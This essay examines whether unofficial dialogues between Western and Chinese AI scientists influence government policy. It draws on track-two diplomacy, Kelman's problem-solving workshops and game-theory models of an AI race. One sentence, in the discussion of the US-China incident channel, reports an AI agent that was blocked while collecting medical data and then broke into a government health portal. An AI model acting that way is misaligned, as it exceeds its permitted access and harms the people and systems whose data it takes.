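# Unofficial dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists on AI safety, and whether they influence governments

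## What unofficial dialogues are and how their influence can be judged

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and sign joint statements about them. The participants speak for themselves, not for their governments. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, runs the series, which began near Oxford in October 2023 and held its fifth meeting in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Other groups hold similar talks. The research group Concordia AI counted twelve such dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. The organisers hope that what experts acknowledge to each other will influence what governments say and do.

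The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. On the first day, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, met with other computer scientists and governance specialists. The group agreed on a list of "red lines", behaviours and capabilities that no AI system should have. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers named one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.ai, but none of the officials.

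Meaghan Tobin, a reporter who covered the next meeting, also wrote that the group had briefed senior officials in Beijing, so there is little doubt that the briefing took place. Its effect is less clear, since hosts tend to be polite to famous guests. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, gave a speech on AI governance. Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech, according to its newsletter AI Safety in China.

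### Tracks one, one-and-a-half and two

Diplomats call official talks between governments track one. Track two means talks between influential people who do not represent their governments. In track one-and-a-half, officials take part in a private capacity alongside non-officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "track two" in the early 1980s, though the practice was already old, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). A process can move from one track to another. Experts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) cite the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began in track two and had become track one by the time they produced the 1993 accords.

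Real meetings fit these labels only loosely. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones describes participants ranging from people with no government ties, to non-officials very close to their governments, to officials attending privately. The Beijing meeting had some of this mixture. Concordia AI counted 24 signatories, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and British government officials. Under a strict definition, the meeting was track one-and-a-half because serving officials took part, but people usually call the series track two.

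The two sides also stand at different distances from the state. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections than American ones, and warned that this may limit what they can say and colour how others hear them. Their example of a body with no real American equivalent is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which draws funds from the central and municipal governments. It co-hosted the March 2024 meeting. Such closeness makes influence easier and also harder to detect: a scientist with friends in a ministry has a short route for carrying an idea home, but may equally be repeating an idea that started in the ministry. (Heide is a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, so the guide is a fair indication of what the IDAIS organisers were trying to do.)

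IDAIS centres on scientists, unlike much of the earlier track-two work on AI. Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in such talks had been foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry.

Governments have good reasons to tolerate unofficial dialogues. Nothing a professor says in one binds a ministry, and the ministry can disown any idea that proves embarrassing. Officials can also test what the USIP experts call "trial balloon" ideas on the other side before anyone has committed to anything. Unofficial contact can continue when official contact stops. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues. Official talks between the US and China on AI safety lapsed for two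 years after a single meeting in May 2024, while the unofficial ones continued.

Official tolerance has limits, though. Guest and colleagues warned that officials might mistake a dialogue for an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy, and that participants might damage their careers by meeting an adversary. Officials can also tolerate a dialogue without being influenced by it. Americans and Iranians held track two meetings for years while their countries had no formal relations, and discussed matters that their governments could not, but DiMaggio, in *Track II Diplomacy*, judged that the meetings had a limited effect on official policy. The difficult step is transfer, the movement of ideas, wording or attitudes from an unofficial meeting into official positions, which a writer in the magazine Canadian Government Executive called "harder than it seems".

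### Recognition of concern and recognition of standing

A dialogue can produce two kinds of recognition, and either may occur without the other. Recognition of concern means that one side accepts the other's fear as real. For example, Silicon UK quoted Toby Ord of Oxford University, who took part in Beijing, as saying that on safety and the red lines "there was remarkable agreement". Recognition of standing means that one side accepts the other as a legitimate party to deal with. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, came close to granting this in September 2026 when, after talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan, he called for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He ranked China second, but he put no other country in the same class as the United States.

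Both sorts are in doubt between the two governments. Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel wrote that officials in Washington were unsure of China's aims, and that some saw China itself as the greatest AI safety risk. They suspect that Beijing may want talks mainly to look responsible or to delay binding rules. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" when he dismissed calls for a slowdown that month.

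Some in China suspect that AI safety is a pretext for restricting the country's access to technology. Kimmel cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media accusing the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In *中国AI威胁论* (2026), a commentary for a state news portal on the "China AI threat" idea, Xie Hui (谢卉) similarly complained that Western politicians and media treat each Chinese advance as a security threat and then use the threat to justify a wider technological blockade. The suspicion has some basis. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, pointed out that Chinese officials have watched Washington invoke national security for blacklists and export controls. When Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, he asked in the same essay for tighter controls on chip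 exports to China.

The reply to Amodei in the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, shows how one of the two recognitions can be given without the other. The editorial dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". It then argued, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026), that shutting China out would itself raise the "risks of loss of control". Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is what Western safety researchers worry about. The editorial therefore accepted the concern, at least in words, but disputed standing. Two weeks earlier, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had done much the same. Its post, 玉渊谭天's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic has caught the American disease"), raised the question of who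 may define the safety boundaries of frontier models. The post said the line between real threats and mere competition "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties", in the translation given by Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

Scientists who convince each other that the danger is real have therefore dealt with only part of the dispute. Meeting in Beijing and Shanghai, with Chinese scientists among the founders, may help with the other part, which concerns standing, but scientists cannot grant standing on behalf of a government.

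Even when people appear to recognize the same concern, this can be partly an accident of vocabulary. CCTV News's (央视新闻) *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实* (2026) reports the researcher Zhu Yan's observation that Chinese has one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". Two people may agree that AI must be 安全 while one is thinking of runaway systems and the other of foreign spies.

### Five levels of official response

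Responding to experts can demand almost nothing of a government or a great deal. From least to most demanding, a government can receive their message, reflect it in official wording, hold official talks, make commitments or change its conduct.

Receipt means that officials have heard or read the experts' views, as they did on the second day in Beijing. It happened again after the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, when the scientists took their new statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The next level is official wording, which means that a leader or ministry adopts the concern in its own texts. For example, Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", though this doesn't show where he got the idea.

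China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, discussing the technology's risks and governance. In Lima that November, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CCTV News (央视新闻) reports this sequence in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

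Changed conduct matters most for safety, and a commitment does not guarantee it. Kimmel gives two warnings from other fields. The American and Chinese militaries had a telephone link for crises, but when the US defence secretary tried to use it during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese side did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. The promise depended on each side judging the other's intent, which neither trusted the other to do, and it was short-lived. For the new AI channel, changed conduct would mean that one government warns the other of a dangerous incident and the other answers. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood the channel was already running, which is encouraging but does not show that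 the governments use it in this way.

Governments can skip some of these levels, and they can fall back to a lower one, as the two-year gap after Geneva shows. The claim that a dialogue "influenced Beijing" means little without a stated level of influence.

### Four checks on a claim of influence

A real change at any level may still owe nothing to the scientists. Four questions help to tell:

1. Did the official step come after the expert one?
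2. Does it repeat something specific to the experts' proposal?
3. Did a known person or paper carry the idea across?
4. Would another cause explain the step just as well?

Timing is the easiest test of influence to pass and to misread. On 21 March 2024, ten days after the scientists' meeting in Beijing ended, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which included provisions on testing and risk management. The United States had introduced the text, and more than 120 countries, including China, had co-sponsored it. Arranging this surely took longer than ten days, so the dates alone don't show that the scientists influenced the resolution.

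Influence is easier to trace when a proposal is specific. Everybody in the field talks about human control, so a mention of it in a speech doesn't show where the idea came from. The Beijing signatories also wanted over a third of AI research and development money to go to safety. If a ministry adopted that fraction, it would be stronger evidence, though not proof, that the dialogue had influenced policy.

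According to the USIP experts, participants and official mediators usually pass on ideas through confidential briefings and memos, or reach the public through speeches, articles and interviews. A briefing with a date and a named official is better evidence than a general claim that the participants were well connected.

The incident channel is a useful test case because Chinese state media have credited it to track-two talks. The CCTV article on "low-hanging fruit" in which Zhu Yan appears describes a sequence in which experts form a consensus in unofficial talks, the consensus passes into policy circles, and leaders confirm it. It gives the channel as its example. The two co-founders of AI Safety Connect, an organisation with close ties to the United Nations, told CCTV that they had long worked for such a channel, so the claim holds up on timing.

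It does worse on specificity, because an emergency line is about the least distinctive proposal two rival powers could arrive at. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. On the carrier, the writers quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, a central figure in the unofficial talks, who agreed that the channel served China's interests. His endorsement does not show which person or document brought the idea to Bessent before he put it to the Chinese delegation on 20 September 2026.

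The warning system could also have had other causes. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, said that the company had discussed a "red phone" between the two countries. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents, blocked while collecting medical data, broke into an Australian government health portal. Incidents like this might be reason enough for two governments to want a warning system. The CCTV account could be right, but the evidence offered for it would look much the same if track-two dialogues had contributed nothing.

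These checks tend to understate influence, because confidential talks leave few documents and a minister who borrows an idea from professors has little reason to credit them publicly. A claim of influence that fails the second or third check is unproved but may still be true. Only the first check can rule influence out, by showing that the official decision came before the experts had said anything.

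The kinds of evidence differ in how much of this path they cover. Theory can show that an acknowledgement among experts could move a government, and under what conditions. Controlled studies compare people who attended a meeting with similar people who did not, and can show that the meeting changed the participants, but those participants seldom include ministers. Comparisons between cases can show whether negotiations went better where unofficial talks had taken place, although the talks may have done well because the prospects were already good. The history of arms control covers the whole path, including changes in government conduct, but for a different technology and a different pair of rivals. Texts can provide dates and show which phrases were borrowed. Testimony can identify who carried ideas from the talks to a government, but witnesses usually want to have had influence. Official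 records can establish what governments said and promised, but only occasionally why.

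## The problem-solving workshop: procedure and theory

Much of the theory of how unofficial talks might change official policy comes from the problem-solving workshop, a small, confidential meeting. Unofficial members of the parties in conflict analyse the conflict together, with a facilitator's help, instead of bargaining over it. John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat who had become an academic in London, developed the method in the mid-1960s. Herbert Kelman, an American social psychologist, gave it detailed rules and a psychological theory.

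### Burton's London meetings

Burton was trying to win an academic argument. His colleagues had challenged him to show that new ideas about perception and decision-making could help where diplomats had failed. He had contacts in Indonesia, so he chose Konfrontasi, the low-level conflict over Malaysia's independence and its inclusion of northern Borneo. According to Christopher Mitchell, who began his career under Burton, representatives of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore met a panel of academics in London for a week in December 1965. (Kelman later placed the meeting in 1966, but Burton's paper on the case, *A case study in the application of international theory* (1966), was written that January, which fits the earlier date better.) The group kept meeting until May 1966, when the countries' leaders were already negotiating officially.

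Burton called his method "controlled communication". He had been reading about social casework, in which the caseworker helps clients find their own answers without condemning them or imposing a cure. A later paper, Burton (1969), *Controlled Communication in the Resolution of Conflict*, compares the two techniques directly. Burton also borrowed from the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations. In its study groups, people from a troubled organisation spent several days examining how they behaved towards each other in the room, as a model of what was going wrong at work.

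Fred Emery, a social scientist from the Tavistock, took part in the first series and soon afterwards described its mistakes in *The Rationalization of Conflict* (Emery, 1966). He wrote that some of the academics immediately raised the disputed territories of Sabah and Sarawak, and the delegates responded by defending their governments' public positions. By his account, the talks progressed only when they turned to a related subject, the British troops based in Singapore and Malaya. After that, the parties had little difficulty agreeing even about Borneo. When one academic asked each side to list its pay-offs, as in bargaining, the delegates firmly refused. Emery also wrote that too many social scientists had come to the early meetings and that they tended to perform for each other.

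Emery thought such talks needed the protection of secrecy and of "freedom from decision making". To keep the talks secret, the organisers prepared a cover story. He argued that people who expect to reach a decision will discuss only what seems likely to contribute to it, and will never consider mere possibilities. The London group therefore decided only what to explore and when, and each participant judged for himself what to tell his government.

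### A Kelman workshop from beginning to end

Kelman met Burton in the summer of 1966 and that autumn joined the panel for Burton's next workshop, on Cyprus. Kelman (2015), in *The Development of Interactive Problem Solving*, called this a turning point in his work and life. In 1971 he and Stephen Cohen, a younger colleague at Harvard, ran a pilot workshop of their own, with their graduate students as apprentice facilitators. They had meant to avoid the Middle East because both men were Jewish, but the students persuaded them to work on it. They invited Egyptians, Israelis and Palestinians. The Egyptians dropped out after a preparatory session, and Kelman worked with Israelis and Palestinians for the next four decades.

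Kelman drew practical lessons from the pilot. Facilitators need not be indifferent to the conflict, but the team should be ethnically balanced. The method works best with only two parties at the table. There was no point in talking about the conflict without Palestinians who identified with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Kelman eventually took part in about 80 workshops and related events, and he set out the procedure in two articles for a journal issue edited by Wessells, McKay and Roe (2010), *Pioneers in Peace Psychology*.

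A typical workshop had three to six participants from each side and two to four facilitators, whom Kelman called the third party. He looked for participants with political influence but no current office, such as members of parliament, former ministers and generals, newspaper editors, and academics who also wrote for the press. They had to come from the mainstream of their societies and be willing to sit with the other side as equals. Each side first met the facilitators separately for four or five hours. The two sides then met together for two to three days, often over a weekend.

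To protect the conversation, the ground rules barred anyone from quoting a participant outside the room and allowed no audience, press or recording. Kelman asked participants to speak to each other, not to their supporters at home, and to treat the conflict as a shared problem without trying to establish who was to blame. They could be angry, but were then supposed to examine what the anger revealed. He considered a workshop successful if participants left with a better understanding of the other side, and did not expect them to agree on anything.

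The agenda had a fixed order:

1. Each side describes the situation and the range of opinion at home.
2. Each side explains its basic needs and fears. The other side listens without arguing, then summarises what it has heard, and the speakers correct the summary.
3. The participants look together for solutions that would meet the needs of both sides.
4. They discuss the political and psychological constraints that would make such solutions hard to accept in each society.
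5. If there is time, they consider how to overcome those constraints.

Kelman delayed discussion of solutions until the participants had heard each other's needs, because otherwise they would propose answers to the wrong problem. He also delayed discussion of constraints, because people who begin with what their public will never accept tend to stop having ideas. He still thought this discussion was very important, since people in a bitter conflict often fail to notice that their opponents also face domestic political pressures.

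The facilitators did not propose solutions or judge the ones they heard. Kelman and Cohen (1976), in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, distinguished three ways they could intervene. In a content observation, the facilitator summarises or points out a similarity between the two positions. In a process observation, the facilitator suggests that something happening in the room resembles what happens between the two societies. For instance, if one side offers what it considers a generous gesture and the other hears an insult, the facilitator might ask whether their governments misread each other in the same way. In a theoretical input, the facilitator offers a social science concept that may help the group see the matter more clearly.

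### Needs and acknowledgement

Burton and Kelman distinguished between settling a conflict and resolving it. According to Kelman in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, a settlement gives each side what its power enables it to get. It can stop the violence, but its stability depends on surveillance by the parties or by outsiders. To resolve the conflict, the parties have to deal with its causes, which Kelman located in unmet or threatened needs for identity, security, recognition, autonomy and justice.

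The Israeli-Palestinian conflict was his main example. Each side denied that the other was an authentic people with rights in the land, because the other's claim seemed to compete with its own. Parties who believe their existence is at stake consider even starting negotiations dangerous. They fear that one concession will lead to another, and that the other side will treat any compromise as a pause before resuming the struggle.

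Acknowledgement is supposed to reduce this fear. If Israelis and Palestinians each accept that the other is a nation, both have some reason to believe that a compromise is meant to last. The same division of territory may become acceptable when it no longer looks like a step towards destruction. Kelman also argued that neither people objectively needs to deny the other's identity to preserve its own. Both nations can be recognised, even though two states cannot own the same land.

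A workshop can therefore produce both recognition of concern and recognition of standing. In at least one anecdote, this worked as Kelman hoped. An Israeli participant sincerely acknowledged the suffering of Palestinians and took some responsibility for it, and a Palestinian participant then gave ground on a disputed issue. The story comes from the psychologist Cynthia Chataway, as reported in a thesis, Winkler (2013), *Interactive Conflict Resolution Using Herbert C. Kelman’s Approach “Interactive Problem Solving”*. It illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often the mechanism operates.

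Critics have questioned whether people in all cultures have the same basic needs, but Winkler points out that Kelman claimed only that people in different cultures share some needs.

A more serious objection is that two parties may understand each other's needs perfectly and still both want the same water, market or military advantage.

### The problem of re-entry

A workshop has to change its participants and get that change into politics, and Kelman saw early on that these aims conflict. Serving officials can apply what they learn immediately, but they are less free to explore ideas and so less likely to learn anything. People far from power can think freely, but decision-makers don't listen to them afterwards. Kelman chose influential non-officials as a compromise.

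The same difficulty affects how friendly the group should become. Participants need enough trust to think together, but if they grow too close, they may lose credibility at home, where nobody else has shared the experience. This is known as the problem of re-entry. Kelman wanted the participants to remain an "uneasy coalition" held together by what he called working trust. This means believing that the other side wants peace for its own reasons, which doesn't require liking them.

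Many Palestinians got approval in advance because they did not want to seem to be offering themselves to Israel as an alternative to the PLO. Kelman first met the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, partly to seek his consent to their participation. Approval made re-entry safer, but participants who need a leader's permission to attend presumably also think about that leader while speaking.

### Rouhana's criticism and the replies

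Nadim Rouhana, who organised Kelman's first continuing workshop with him in 1990, complained in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, a chapter on the field's theory, that practitioners had not explained how changing a few people would alter a conflict between societies. They described their final goal as a "contribution" to peace, without specifying what would change or how. He made an exception for Burton, whose original model had decision-makers choose the participants and receive the group's solution. Kelman's participants had more freedom, but their ideas had a less direct and less certain route to decision-makers.

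Rouhana divided that path into stages. Participants must learn something at the workshop, retain it at home and then use it in what they say and do. If two-thirds of the people who reached each stage got through it, fewer than a third of the original participants would get through all three, and they would still have to influence other people.

Rouhana especially doubted that participants would retain what they had learned. Back home, they again hear only their own side's account of each new incident. He saw signs of this "unlearning" in his own continuing groups, whose members could not always apply earlier insights to new events, especially when relations between the two sides were bad. Participants who do remember may keep quiet for fear of seeming to side with the enemy, or may qualify an idea so heavily that little of it remains.

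Rouhana offered a partial answer by listing ways in which workshops might have an effect. They can make it more respectable to meet the enemy, for example, or let participants find out which proposals the other side would never accept. They can give future negotiators practice. They can also produce ideas that lie unused until a change of leadership or a shift in power makes them attractive. This last effect is plausible but very hard to test, because an idea that has failed so far could still be useful later. Rouhana conceded that such efforts could yield nothing.

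Kelman replied that the working goal was to change political culture so that the parties became more receptive to negotiation, a more modest aim than ending a conflict. In a 2008 article summarised by Winkler, he also proposed evaluating each step by which a workshop might have an effect. Researchers would ask whether the participants had suitable connections, whether their discussion became less polemical, whether their attitudes and political behaviour changed, and whether they passed anything on to others.

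This answers the charge of vagueness well, since each link can visibly fail, but it does less to show that the links hold. Kelman would not tape his sessions, because he put participants' needs before those of research, and he thought control groups very difficult to arrange. These choices were defensible, but they leave outsiders with little direct evidence of what happened in the sessions. The later links, from a participant's newspaper article to a minister's decision, are even harder to observe.

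### How far scientists' dialogues resemble workshops

Like Kelman's participants, most of the AI scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 were influential but did not hold office. They also face a version of re-entry, since researchers who sign a joint statement go home to countries where many officials still distrust the other side. Rouhana's question, applied to them, is what happens between the signing of the statement and a ministry's decision.

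The psychological part of the theory fits much less well. Computer scientists from Beijing and Montreal share a profession and its standards of argument, and neither has to deny the other's identity to keep their own. Kelman held his workshops at universities so that academic norms would displace the norms of the conflict for a few days. Scientists bring academic norms with them. This makes their conversation easier, but it also means that their agreement is weaker evidence that the meeting changed anybody. The Beijing group settled its list of red lines in a day, which suggests that its members had largely agreed before they arrived. (Rouhana noticed something similar in workshops, where many participants had stopped seeing the other side as monsters long before they came.)

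The scientists also cannot give the kind of acknowledgement that Kelman considered most valuable, which comes from a member of one party and is addressed to the other, as when an Israeli politician recognises Palestinian nationhood. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known Western signatories in Beijing, are both based in Canada. They can speak with authority about the dangers of AI, but not about what the United States intends towards China. Former officials such as Fu Ying are closer to the people Kelman recruited, and so are the foreign policy and military specialists who dominated earlier track-two talks on AI.

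The rivalry also involves interests that better understanding would not change. Two governments may each accept that the other fears losing control of AI, and each still want the military and commercial advantage of having the stronger system. Kelman's theory is most helpful where mistrust prevents the parties from seeing a bargain that would suit them both, and less helpful where they see the bargain clearly but one of them prefers to race.

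The other large difference is that IDAIS meetings produce published consensus statements, which the participants agree on and sign. Emery wanted no decisions made at the meetings, and Kelman did not expect agreement. A closer parallel is the Joint Working Group on Israeli-Palestinian Relations, which Kelman and Rouhana chaired from 1994 to 1999 with the aim of writing joint papers. It held 15 full meetings, drafted four papers and published three. The group kept its talks confidential until its members were ready to publish. Kelman reported in the issue edited by Wessells and colleagues that the members knew the public would eventually associate them with the results, and that this constrained the discussion enough that he had to modify his usual method.

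A signed text does help with some of the problems Rouhana identified. Its wording stays the same after the participants go home, and a signatory who later has doubts must at least explain them. Officials who were not present can read it. But people who know they must sign something by the end of the meeting have less reason to float half-formed ideas or admit where their own side is weak. An organiser can reduce this problem by separating exploration from drafting, as the Joint Working Group did, but that took years, and there may not be that much time for AI safety.

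Scientists are also better equipped for some parts of Kelman's agenda than for others. They can explain what they fear and work out technical measures that would make both countries safer. Discussing constraints requires political knowledge, such as which ministry would object to an inspection or what a president could defend in Congress. A dialogue among scientists alone might produce a sound proposal without discovering why neither government can accept it.

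## How a joint expert statement could change a government's choice

Workshop theory mostly concerns the participants, but a published statement can also reach officials who did not attend. It could affect their decisions in two ways. It could reassure each government that the other side is worried too, so neither has to assume that the other won't match its caution. Or the experts behind it could persuade a government to see its own interests differently. Such persuasion requires evidence about the technology. Scientists know far more about that than about a rival's intentions, which they would need evidence of to reassure a government.

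### Reassurance through common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose that American and Chinese officials each hear privately from their own scientists that AI could escape human control. Both governments are now worried, but neither knows that the other is. An American official may still think that China will press ahead and that American caution would only give away the lead. Even if Washington learns that Beijing is worried, Chinese officials who don't know that Washington is worried may race out of fear, which gives Washington a reason to race as well.

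A public text signed by experts from both countries can remove several layers of this doubt at once, because each government can read it and knows that the other can too. Guest and colleagues gave this as a reason for organisers to publish a summary after a dialogue. They hoped a summary might prevent a situation in which American and Chinese actors both skip safety measures because neither expects the other to reciprocate. Each further statement presumably adds less, since some experts in China had already signed the 2023 open letters on AI risk.

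A joint statement makes it common knowledge only that the experts who signed it are worried. How much this should change a government's behaviour depends on what the worry of the other country's experts reveals about that country's government.

### A worked example

Game theorists call this kind of situation an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Both players do best if both cooperate, but each does worst by cooperating alone, so each will cooperate only if confident enough that the other will. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model the race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything) this way. They argue that a race would risk war, loss of control of the AI and, in the United States, the end of liberal democracy, so both governments should prefer mutual restraint.

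Each government chooses either restraint or racing. The table shows the payoff to the government making the choice, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | The other side shows restraint | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability this government assigns to the other side showing restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the probability at 0.4 will race, even though it would prefer that neither side did.

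Now suppose that leading scientists in the other country sign a joint statement. They have a 0.8 chance of signing if their government is inclined to restraint, and a 0.5 chance if it intends to race. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 0.52

This is an improvement, but the government still races. If signing has bad consequences for scientists in a country that intends to race, the second figure might be 0.2 instead of 0.5. The belief then rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and the government chooses restraint.

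A government that initially puts the probability that the other country is restrained at 0.4 will change its choice only if the statement is at least three times as likely to come from a restrained country as from a racing one. The signatories' fame and the strength of the wording matter only if they affect this ratio. A failure to sign would also change the government's belief, reducing it from 0.4 to about 0.14 in the version where signing has drawbacks, so a dialogue that breaks down in public could do harm.

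Confidence needs to reach the threshold in both governments. If American confidence rises to 0.73 and Chinese confidence stays at 0.4, even a well-disposed Chinese government will race, and an American government that realises this has no reason to hold back.

The threshold also depends on how bad it would be to show restraint alone. If that payoff is −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 6/7, and a belief of 0.73 is no longer enough. Some officials may well think restraint alone would be that bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". By similar reasoning, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

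Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, a government does better by cooperating if the chance that the other side will cooperate is above only 1/9. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so how much trust governments need is in dispute.

### The cheap-talk objection

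One objection is that statements are cheap talk, so easy to make that they prove little. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. (Oliver Guest also co-wrote the guide for dialogue organisers.) They discuss official diplomacy and track two together, and call private diplomatic assurances a "canonical example" of cheap talk. In the worked example, if the statement were cheap talk, scientists in a racing country would be as likely to sign it as those in a restrained one. Both probabilities would be 0.8, and the belief would stay at 0.4.

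One reply is that signing may damage a scientist's career or standing at home, which is a good reason to think that signatories mean what they sign. But signatures can reassure only if signing is riskier where the government intends to race. If scientists everywhere risk the scorn of colleagues who think the danger is imaginary, fewer will sign in both kinds of country, and the ratio of signatures between them may hardly change.

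A government can send a false signal even when doing so requires a sacrifice. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to dominate its rivals has more to gain from their trust than a harmless state does, because trust gives it time. A state with such plans will therefore readily make a sacrifice that is the same whatever it does later. By the same logic, a government that intended to race might encourage its scientists to sign a joint statement. Some American officials already suspect that Beijing wants AI talks mainly to look responsible. If a government that intended to race were more likely to produce signatures than one that did not, a statement should make its rival trust it less.

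Patell and Guest put more hope in penalties that a state faces only if it breaks its word. Voters or other countries might punish a leader who breaks a public promise, for example. But these penalties may be too weak, because American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a state with an overwhelming lead in AI might stop caring about its reputation. Katzke and Futerman also consider a public statement a relatively weak commitment. They rely more on verification, which would let each side check the other's compliance, although inspectors might also learn military secrets. Scientists could help design these checks, which would probably reassure a government more than their signatures on a statement.

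Statements can still be useful despite this objection. Patell and Guest describe the evidence from diplomacy as noisy but of some value, and a rival who is already fairly confident may need little more evidence. In the worked example, a government that starts with a confidence of 0.6 instead of 0.4 reaches about 0.71 after even the weaker statement, and so chooses restraint. Patell and Guest also recommend continuing contact, because a country's intentions can change with its leaders. A statement signed under one American president is poor evidence of the next one's intentions.

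Actions might reassure a rival more than statements do. In the 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side make a small unilateral move to reduce tension and see whether the other reciprocates. Wagner (1991) summarises this approach in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country could share its AI safety research to signal that it wants to cooperate and avoid a race. However, they also argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. If so, even a racing government would have a reason to share safety research, which makes sharing a weaker signal of cooperation.

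### What a signature shows about a government

Even a sincere signature reassures a rival government only if scientists' views are evidence of what their own government will do. This differs between the two countries because Chinese participants are likely to be closer to their government. A scientist at a state-funded institute in Beijing is unlikely to sign a text about limiting AI if the authorities object, so the signature is fairly good evidence that officials tolerate the message. It is weaker evidence of what the scientist privately believes, since official approval is a reason to sign even without agreeing with the text.

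Allowing scientists to sign a statement falls well short of restraining AI development. A ministry might let its scientists sign because it agrees with them, because the other signatories are prestigious, or because it hopes the statement will slow the Americans down. Still, a government set on racing to develop AI might not want its best-known scientists to call publicly for limits that critics could later quote against it. This is the strongest argument for a figure nearer 0.2 than 0.5 on the Chinese side.

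An American professor's signature, by contrast, is probably sincere, because nobody in Washington arranged it, but for the same reason it is very weak evidence of what the White House will do. Suppose that American scientists have a 0.8 chance of signing under a restrained administration and a 0.7 chance under a racing one. Chinese confidence in American restraint would then rise only from 0.4 to 0.43. A joint statement might therefore reassure Washington about Beijing without doing much to reassure Beijing about Washington, and mutual restraint requires both governments to be reassured.

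Scientists who are independent of the state are believable but cannot speak for it. If the state controls them, their statement may reflect its wishes, but a rival can dismiss it as a claim the state could make whether or not it was true. The most informative signatories may be people in between, such as former officials who know how their government thinks and would lose credibility on both sides if they misrepresented it.

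### When a government would rather win

So far, we have assumed that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If its payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and restraint is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 2 + 3p. That requires p to be at least 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even a government that was certain the other side would hold back would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back.

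This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Reassurance does not help here, because a government that wants to win will defect even if it trusts the other side. Reassurance might even embolden a government that had feared a close race.

Researchers disagree about which game in game theory describes AI competition. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based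 on "common knowledge of the global risks".

The model provides little support for joint statements. It assumes that both countries already have the same information and see the risks the same way, so it leaves out the uncertainty that a statement is supposed to reduce.

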